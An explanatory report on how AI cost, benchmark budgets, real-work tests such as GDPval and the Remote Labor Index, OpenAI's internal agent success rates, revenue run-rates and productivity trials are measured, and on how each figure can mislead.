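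The cheapest model also depends on the task. Erol and colleagues compared models from 2024 and early 2025. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as a small Llama model. On hard competition mathematics, the average cost was $15.33 with the small Llama model and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Both averages assume that an expert solves any problem the expert could solve for less than the model.

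### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks AI prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, but the cost of running the record-holding model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Matching the old record now costs a tenth of what it did. A newspaper could report either change as the trend in "the cost of AI".

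The rates are uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points, and the interval was wide enough to include a price rise. The rate also varied with the level of ability, at 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

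Other studies give very different figures because they measure different prices. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token of models reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It now considers those figures poor evidence for the cost of a task, partly because they don't account for how much more text reasoning models write. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices halved about every 1.1 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. These declines are much slower, presumably because a buyer in the same price tier gets a better model each year. A speaker could therefore cite a source for saying that prices roughly halve every year or that they fall 900-fold.

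Some progress on benchmarks comes from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, GPQA scores improved at about half the usual rate. Higher spending made much less difference on competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. The GPQA result also depends on the sample of models, since adjusting for cost changed nothing among the seven record-setting models alone.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled about every month. Researchers may be giving their agents more tasks, so the cost per task isn't necessarily doubling.

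Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposes comparing models with people by hourly rate, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the hours a person would need. Using a METR chart from 2025, Ord estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half, where it would still fail half the time.

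Ord concludes that hourly costs at the frontier are probably rising exponentially, so practical use will fall further behind the time-horizon trend. The evidence is weak. The chart has few models, and the prices of the most expensive ones are only METR's estimates. It also shows the spending limit for each task, while many successful runs finish well below that limit. A few very long tasks can determine how high the limit has to be, so dividing it by the horizon probably overstates what an ordinary task costs.

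### One model, many scores

A tester has to stop an agent at some point, and when they stop it can greatly change the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines this effect in up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic took five benchmarks with far more tokens than testers usually allow. When the work grew too long for a model to handle, summaries replaced the older parts. Models could submit up to 999 answers in each run.

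| Benchmark | Top of usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

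Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can use them to search for a solution, test it and try again. On HealthBench, where a model has little to test an answer against, a budget over 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is much less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems.

The scoring was also generous, because a run on most of the benchmarks counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model had no way of knowing which one. In an office, someone would still have to find the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points if it was told after each answer whether it was correct, but only 9 points if it wasn't told.

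McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally made better use of large budgets. The newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, though token savings were less widespread. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. Testing this year's model with a budget that was adequate for last year's may therefore understate what it can do.

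AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates 80% time horizons on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, which is about sixfold growth a year. A trend 60% steeper would mean doubling every 2.9 months, or about seventeenfold growth a year, and an adviser could honestly give a minister either figure.

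A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. In these examples, token use rises faster than task length, although AISI describes the two as proportional. If the figures are right, AI's price advantage over people would shrink as tasks get longer.

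The larger budget may still be cheap compared with hiring an expert. If tokens cost an average of $2 per million, 50 million would cost $100, while 14 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $2,100. A 2.5-million-token limit would end the test after $5, and few employers would give up on a two-day job after spending so little.

### The expenditure horizon

For many jobs, it helps to know how much of a budget to spend on AI before hiring a person instead. In July, METR (2026) introduced a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human, each given that amount, make equal progress on a problem. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, but then they slow down while people keep finding more.

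METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It based this on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record.

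Six models then worked alone on the record from March 2026, each spending up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to the contest's progress.

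The result depends heavily on the price of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost 40% of what METR assumed, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be about 27 times shorter, and GPT-5.5 would be ahead. METR considers its estimate of human effort highly uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out much of the time people spent reading and discussing ideas. A higher estimate would lengthen the horizons. On the other hand, the contest's maintainer would have rejected some of the models' changes as too fragile. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

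If an AI has "an expenditure horizon of $3,300", someone who spends $3,300 on it saves nothing, because a person would have achieved as much for the same money. A board could easily misread the figure as what the AI is worth. The AI saves money when the buyer spends less than that. For example, an agent that finds a 1% improvement for $500 saves $2,000 compared with hiring a person. The buyer should switch to a person once the agent's next improvement would cost more than a person's.

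The horizon also becomes undefined once agents outperform people at every budget, because the two curves no longer cross. METR suggests that the ratio of a person's cost to the AI's cost for a given result would still work. Neither measure covers people and AI working together, which may be better than either alone.

### Choosing the budget that flatters

A vendor who knows the whole curve can advertise the most favourable point on it. Suppose two companies test their models at three budgets.

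| Budget per task | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 35% |
| $10 | 55% | 60% |
| $100 | 57% | 80% |

Model C's vendor will show results at $1 per task, Model D's vendor will show results at $100, and both can use real data to call their model the leader. Model D's vendor could go further and put the 80% score on one slide and "from $1 per task" on the next. A chart of scores alone would also leave out that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task in one high-scoring run on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

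Vendors can also choose the comparison that suits what they sell. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, because they started from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the usual range. A vendor selling large budgets would quote the first figure rather than the second, which would suit a vendor selling a cheap service.

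The choice of unit can also affect how far a cheap model seems to lag behind an expensive one. If the cheap model improves from 90% to 99% while the expensive one goes from 99% to 99.9%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 0.9, but the cheap model still makes ten times as many errors. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, models with a fixed training budget eventually catch up with models whose budgets keep growing. On measures without a maximum, such as time horizon, the gap may never close.

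A buyer can avoid most of these tricks by asking what each model scored at the same two dollar budgets, one small and one large, and whether the score was still rising at the larger one. The buyer should also ask whether the model had several tries and who picked the winning answer. Erol and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among many answers, a common way to raise a score, rarely improved results enough to justify its cost.

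### When cost matters for risk

A high price keeps a dangerous AI capability only from people who can't afford it, and usually not for long. Epoch AI gives the example of software that costs $50,000 to copy with the first AI capable of doing so. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 after two years, and if it falls fivefold a year, $2,000. Epoch AI warns that the decline could slow, since very small models may never have strong general abilities, and benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of models trained to imitate larger ones. The measured rates of decline come from mathematics, science and programming tests, so they may not hold for dangerous tasks.

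Which budget matters most depends on whom a ministry is worried about. A hostile state could pay $50,000 for one successful attack, so the high end of the curve shows what it can already do. The low end is a better guide to what thousands of petty criminals could do. Attackers may also need only one success in many attempts, and they can often see for free whether an attack has worked. Without the $10 check, the cheap but unreliable model A is again the better buy.

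Price also matters less once anyone can download a model of similar ability, because its developer can no longer raise the price or refuse a customer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

Whether cheap models become as dangerous as expensive ones depends on the kind of harm. If a task has a fixed difficulty, such as breaking into an old system that nobody updates, cheap models will eventually be able to do it. If attackers and defenders keep improving in response to each other, the better model may keep its advantage. Fogelson and colleagues point out that these cases call for different policies. In the first case, a government has to prepare for an ability that many people will have. In the second, it can concentrate on a few rich developers and their customers.

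A ministry that tests models only at an ordinary user's budget will discover a dangerous ability at about the time ordinary users get it. Testing with 100 times that budget could give two to three years' warning, if prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year and the larger budget is enough to bring out the ability.

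## Tests on real paid work

Cost per solved task is useful to a firm only if the tasks resemble the firm's own work, so some testers take their tasks from work that people do for pay. Two such tests came out about a month apart in the autumn of 2025. The best model on GDPval matched or beat a human expert in almost half of the comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects.

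### GDPval

OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test named after gross domestic product, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and film editors, in nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task typically comes with reference files and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks took experts about seven hours each on average.

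Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's product with the human's, without knowing which was which. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied. In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A score of 83% means that graders preferred the human expert's work in only 17% of comparisons, not that AI can do 83% of professional work. If two equally good experts competed and graders called a tie 10% of the time, each would win or tie 55% of the comparisons, so a score a little above 50% means parity with one expert's product on this kind of task. The score also depends on the graders' taste, since two of them gave the same verdict only about 71% of the time.

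OpenAI's announcement said that models did the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, counting only the model's running time and the price of its tokens. The GDPval paper also counts the expert's time, which is 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check someone else's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes. If the expert lets it try once, checks the result, and redoes the task whenever the model's work is worse than the expert's own, which happens 61.2% of the time, the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.612 × 404, or about 361 minutes. That saves the expert 43 minutes per task. With a model that scores 83% and takes as long to run and check, the average falls to about 182 minutes, less than half the original time. A manager would want the average that includes checking and redoing the work, because "100 times faster" describes only the model.

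GDPval tasks also come with everything the model needs. When OpenAI shortened the instructions so that the model had to work out more of the context, GPT-5 did worse. An average of wins and ties treats all losses alike, although experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as giving a dangerous diagnosis.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. On average, the projects took the freelancers 29 hours and cost about $630, though half cost $200 or less. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept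 it as at least as good.

The best agent at the time, from the company Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Claude Opus 4.5, released about a month later, reached 3.75%, or nine projects. A difference of three projects could easily be due to chance. Many of the failures were basic. Agents handed in files that would not open, videos far shorter than the client had ordered, and drawings of a house that looked different from one view to the next.

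Much of the contrast with GDPval comes from the size of the projects. Twenty-nine hours is about as long as four GDPval tasks take. If a project had four independent parts and an agent had a 47.6% chance of doing each one well enough, it would get all four right only about 5% of the time. The kind of work also differs, because GDPval tasks tend to involve documents, which models can produce as text or code, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to notice errors in still or moving images.

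The same arithmetic is a reason not to be reassured by a score near zero. If a model has an 83% chance of completing each of four parts, its chance of completing all four is 47%. Real projects are not four independent parts, so this isn't a forecast for the Remote Labor Index, but it shows how scores on a test of whole projects can stay almost flat for a long time and then rise quickly. The first scores on both tests are for models that are now more than a year old. A briefing that uses either should give the date, and should not present 2.5% as the share of freelance work that AI can do today.

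### A real employer's standard

In a November 2026 review for Epoch AI, Hong judged AI models by the standard expected of an employee, which is more demanding than GDPval's. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra failed to meet it. This is one employer's judgement of its own tasks, so it can't support a percentage. It does show that a model can nearly tie with experts on self-contained tasks and still fail to meet an actual employer's standard. An employee has to know which of last month's decisions still apply and whom to ask, and GDPval leaves that out by design.

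### What OpenAI's staff hand to agents

A company can look at how agents do on the work its staff already give them instead of writing a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) does this for the company's research organisation. It divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs.

The inputs include how much staff use agents, how the cost of that use compares with that of human labour, and how researchers divide their time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September and about four times the mid-August figure. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, more than double that of September. OpenAI warns that part of the rise can come from a switch to more expensive models or from changes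 in how the agents work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That total includes any time agents were stuck in loops as well as time they worked productively.

The study also estimates that staff contributions to safety and alignment work, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

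The process measures include research activity and researchers' opinions. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas for GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

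The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and an OpenAI version of the capability index, which are easy to count but hard to interpret. For example, an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but noted that the company's available compute had also grown greatly.

The success rates got the most attention. They are the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long the tasks were estimated to take a person.

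| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September edition, an AI classifier reviewed the sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Unlike GDPval's tasks, these aren't graded by experts. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The November study used an updated method, so a briefing shouldn't combine its figures with September's in a single trend line.

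OpenAI's main caveat is that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose that in both March and October, agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks rise from about a quarter of the delegated work in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%. The rate could therefore double because researchers learned which tasks not to delegate, even if the agents had not improved.

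The bias can also run the other way, because harder requests would hide some of the agents' improvement, and the September edition found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or difficult. Changes in delegation are very unlikely to explain the whole rise, given how fast models improved on fixed tests over the same months, but it is unknown how much of the rise comes from better agents.

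Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, and on 25% of those that involved writing the code OpenAI uses to run its models and serve them to customers. The other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished with some help, so Udinmwen (2026) overstates the result in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by writing that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". In the September edition, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, which might be a rescue or a one-line answer to a question. For a firm that plans to keep its staff, the rate of success with a little help may be more useful than the rate without it.

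### Naam's case against the charts

The writer Ramez Naam used these data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong.

1. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, because a program has to be able to mark the answer right or wrong. Real work is messier, even in computer science.

2. Forecasters extend METR's time-horizon chart to newer models by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into hours. For the best model on 1 September 2026, this gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success.

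3. OpenAI and Google now have data on the work their staff actually give to agents. Naam calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

4. The gap remains when the models match. If one compares the converted horizon of the model behind the internal data with the internal result, the factor is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

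5. The gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly than the forecasts imply.

Naam concludes that the charts mislead people about how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence lose much of their support. AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario, does even worse in this comparison, with factors of 111 and 114.

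The twelve-minute figure can be consistent with agents finishing 46% of tasks that last two to four hours, because it is based on a demanding standard, an 80% success rate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. It starts with the success rates for OpenAI's two bands, places each at the middle of its band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), and fits the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses.

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March | October |
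|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The third premise therefore looks about right. The fifth depends heavily on the choice of 80%. At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's 3.6 months. At 80% success, it hardly changed. But any two points fit such a curve perfectly, and both of these come from tasks of two hours or more, so the 80% figures are extrapolations to much shorter tasks. They are good enough to check an order of magnitude but too unreliable to establish a trend.

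### The replies

Some of the tasks in OpenAI's sample may be impossible, even for a human. A researcher might ask an agent to implement an idea that can't work, or to fix a fault in a system the agent has no permission to change. METR, by contrast, tries to remove broken tasks from its suite. Impossible tasks matter a great deal at 80% success, because even a perfect agent could not reach that rate if more than a fifth of all tasks were impossible. One can redo the October calculation by assuming that the same share of tasks is impossible at every length and leaving those tasks out.

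| Share of impossible tasks | October horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 77 minutes |

Even if nearly a third of the requests were hopeless, which seems high, the horizon would rise less than fivefold, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 7. So this reply explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Critics also object to the conversion from ECI to hours. It is indirect, and it extends well beyond the range in which METR had reliable measurements when the conversion was worked out. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points at the original conversion rate. That is almost two years of progress at the pace Epoch AI measured, so the conversion would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole gap. An error of 5 or 10 points is much more plausible, and would multiply or divide Naam's factor by two or four.

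METR's results of November 2026 allow a comparison without the index or the conversion. They suggest that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is still about 18 times as long as the roughly two and a quarter hours at 50% success on OpenAI's internal work. Both figures are rough and may not describe the same models, but the gap between them is large.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check this. Public scores give little reason to expect a large enough lead. When Fable 5.2 came out, it scored five points above OpenAI's best model on the index, which would be worth about one doubling.

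Task selection matters most, and it doesn't consistently favour one side. Researchers presumably avoid giving agents work they expect to go wrong, and OpenAI counts only tasks with a clear outcome. Both choices should make the agents look better. But OpenAI and METR may also measure task length differently. A two-hour task at METR takes a skilled newcomer two hours. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time needed by a researcher who already knows the project, the same work counts as shorter at OpenAI. An agent could then do equally well on both and still appear to have a much shorter horizon at OpenAI.

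METR's own data point to a real difference between kinds of task. Kinniment and colleagues note that models did worse on METR's costlier tasks, which brings those results closer to OpenAI's figures. The gap begins to appear within METR's suite as tasks become more like real projects, which suggests that it isn't due only to one company's classifier or a faulty conversion. It may well persist, since reinforcement learning gives models the most practice on the work that is easiest to put in a benchmark.

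### What the dispute leaves standing

Naam is right that nobody should read the time-horizon chart as the length of job that a firm can leave an agent to do unsupervised. METR has never said it shows that, but forecasters and headline writers often read it that way. The factor of 33 is much less certain. Plausible changes to the share of impossible tasks and to the conversion could put it below 10 or above 100, so a briefing that quoted it would replace one falsely precise number with another.

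In the data from inside OpenAI, success without help doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Changes in delegation account for an unknown part of that increase, but these data don't show that progress is slow either. Reliability seems to lag. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a morning, but can't be trusted with fifteen-minute tasks, saves time only for someone who can check its work.

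That is a reason for a board to run its own version of OpenAI's study before it plans around anyone's chart. It could record a few hundred tasks that its staff give to agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and note whether someone had to step in. It should also repeat a fixed set of those tasks every few months, because otherwise it won't know whether the agents have improved or the staff have become better at choosing what to give them.

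## Revenue, use and productivity

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on samples of paid work, while economic data cover what happens when firms and individuals use it. AI's "economic value" can mean what customers pay for it, how much they use it, how much more they produce with it, or how much better off it makes them.

Revenue alone can mislead a minister about AI's value, because a price cut can lower revenue without making the AI less useful. Suppose a hospital pays $10,000 a month for an AI that drafts its doctors' notes. Eighty of its 100 doctors use it, and the doctors see 3% more patients an hour on average. If the supplier halves its price in response to a rival's offer, AI revenue falls by $5,000 a month, but use and productivity stay the same and the hospital saves $5,000 a month.

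### Run-rate revenue

Fast-growing companies often quote an annualised run-rate, which scales up the sales of a recent period to a full year. If a company's monthly sales rise evenly from $1 billion to $2 billion over a year, they average $1.5 billion a month and total $18 billion for the year. Its run-rate at the end of that year is 12 × $2 billion, or $24 billion. That would be an accurate forecast for the following year only if monthly sales stayed at $2 billion.

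The gap between run-rate and annual revenue widens when growth is faster. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The company put its year-end run-rate at about $9 billion in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

| Date | Anthropic's run-rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion |
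| May 2026 | over $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion (press reports) |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion |

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) takes the latest run-rate figure from an amended filing for Anthropic's stock market listing and explains how Anthropic calculates it. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. A customer who spends an extra $100 million on a one-off project during those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run-rate. In the filing, Anthropic warns that the figure is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

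Anthropic's standard accounting revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Its revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion. A speaker could describe Anthropic as a $35 billion, $68 billion or $81 billion business, so a board would need to know how the number was calculated.

Projections are even more sensitive to the choice of months. The run-rate rose 14% in October, and a year at that pace would take it to about $390 billion. At the average pace of August and September, about 4.5% a month, it would be less than $140 billion after a year.

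Revenue growth is also a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52% if customers had used the models just as much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown to competition, since customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and mentions claims that usage dips in the third quarter anyway. Anthropic can lose sales to a strong rival model even while AI keeps improving.

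Comparing companies is difficult too. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) compared Anthropic's $65 billion with $40 billion for OpenAI, but cautioned that the two may not measure revenue the same way. Their formulas are similar (The Information reports that OpenAI multiplies four weeks' revenue by 13), but they may differ in what they count as revenue. When customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic records the sales gross, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80.

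Profit gives critics and admirers even more room to choose a figure that suits them. In the third quarter, Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it a non-cash accounting charge, but its adjusted operating income was $2.5 billion.

### Why adoption rates differ

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, one firm employs 910 people and nine small firms employ ten each. Only the large firm has bought AI, and a tenth of its staff use it, each for one hour of a 40-hour week.

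| Definition of adoption | Rate |
|---|---|
| Firms that have bought AI | 10% |
| Workers whose employer has bought AI | 91% |
| Workers who use AI | 9% |
| Working hours spent using AI | 0.2% |

Every rate in the table is correct. Real surveys also differ in whether they count people who have ever tried AI or only those who used it last week, and in whether they count using a search engine with AI answers as AI use.

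Published figures for AI use in software development vary widely. Dubach puts the share of developers who use AI coding tools at 93%. Daniotti and colleagues measured the share of code instead, and found that less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced ones in 27%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects, and found them in 17% by the end of the study. That is a minimum, because developers can paste in code from a chatbot without leaving a trace.

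An adoption rate can also saturate, like a benchmark. Once 93% of developers use AI, the rate has almost no room to rise, however much more they come to rely on it. Spending per customer can still show that growing reliance. The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. An adoption survey would have counted those customers once in each year and found no change.

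More use of AI doesn't necessarily mean more output. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. The gains came entirely from experienced programmers, who used AI less than inexperienced ones.

### Trials with and without AI

The best way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to decide at random who may use it, or for which tasks. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Tasks took about 20% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

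That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much, but the gap between what people believed and what was measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents presumably used some of the extra speed for work that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

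METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Those who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but the intervals around both estimates ran from a substantial speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

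A trial can miss a large benefit if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI halves the time needed for four of ten equally long tasks and doesn't affect the other six. It saves 20% of the total time. But if developers leave out those four tasks because they refuse to do them without AI, even a flawless trial of the other six will find no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

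METR also points out that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With three agents in parallel, each task takes three hours from start to finish, but the developer completes three tasks in that time instead of one and a half. Timing each task would show a 50% slowdown, although output had doubled.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Field studies don't require finding people willing to give up AI, but they can't separate its effect from other factors as cleanly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The AI-written changes had a median of 66 lines, against 41 for the others, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target just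 by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Checking the work was harder. AI-written pull requests took 22% longer from start to finish than others of similar size by the same person in the same month. The share of all pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting more work bypass human reviewers, who did not get faster. The low rate of reversals suggests there were few obvious faults, but some faults take years to appear.

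Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect on both code and finished products. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and data on when those developers used AI. Coding activity, counted in saved changes to a program, rose 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose only 50% and releases only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

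Nobody assigned the tools at random, so some developers may have adopted them just as they were about to get busier. That could inflate all the gains, but it wouldn't easily explain why they shrink at each stage.

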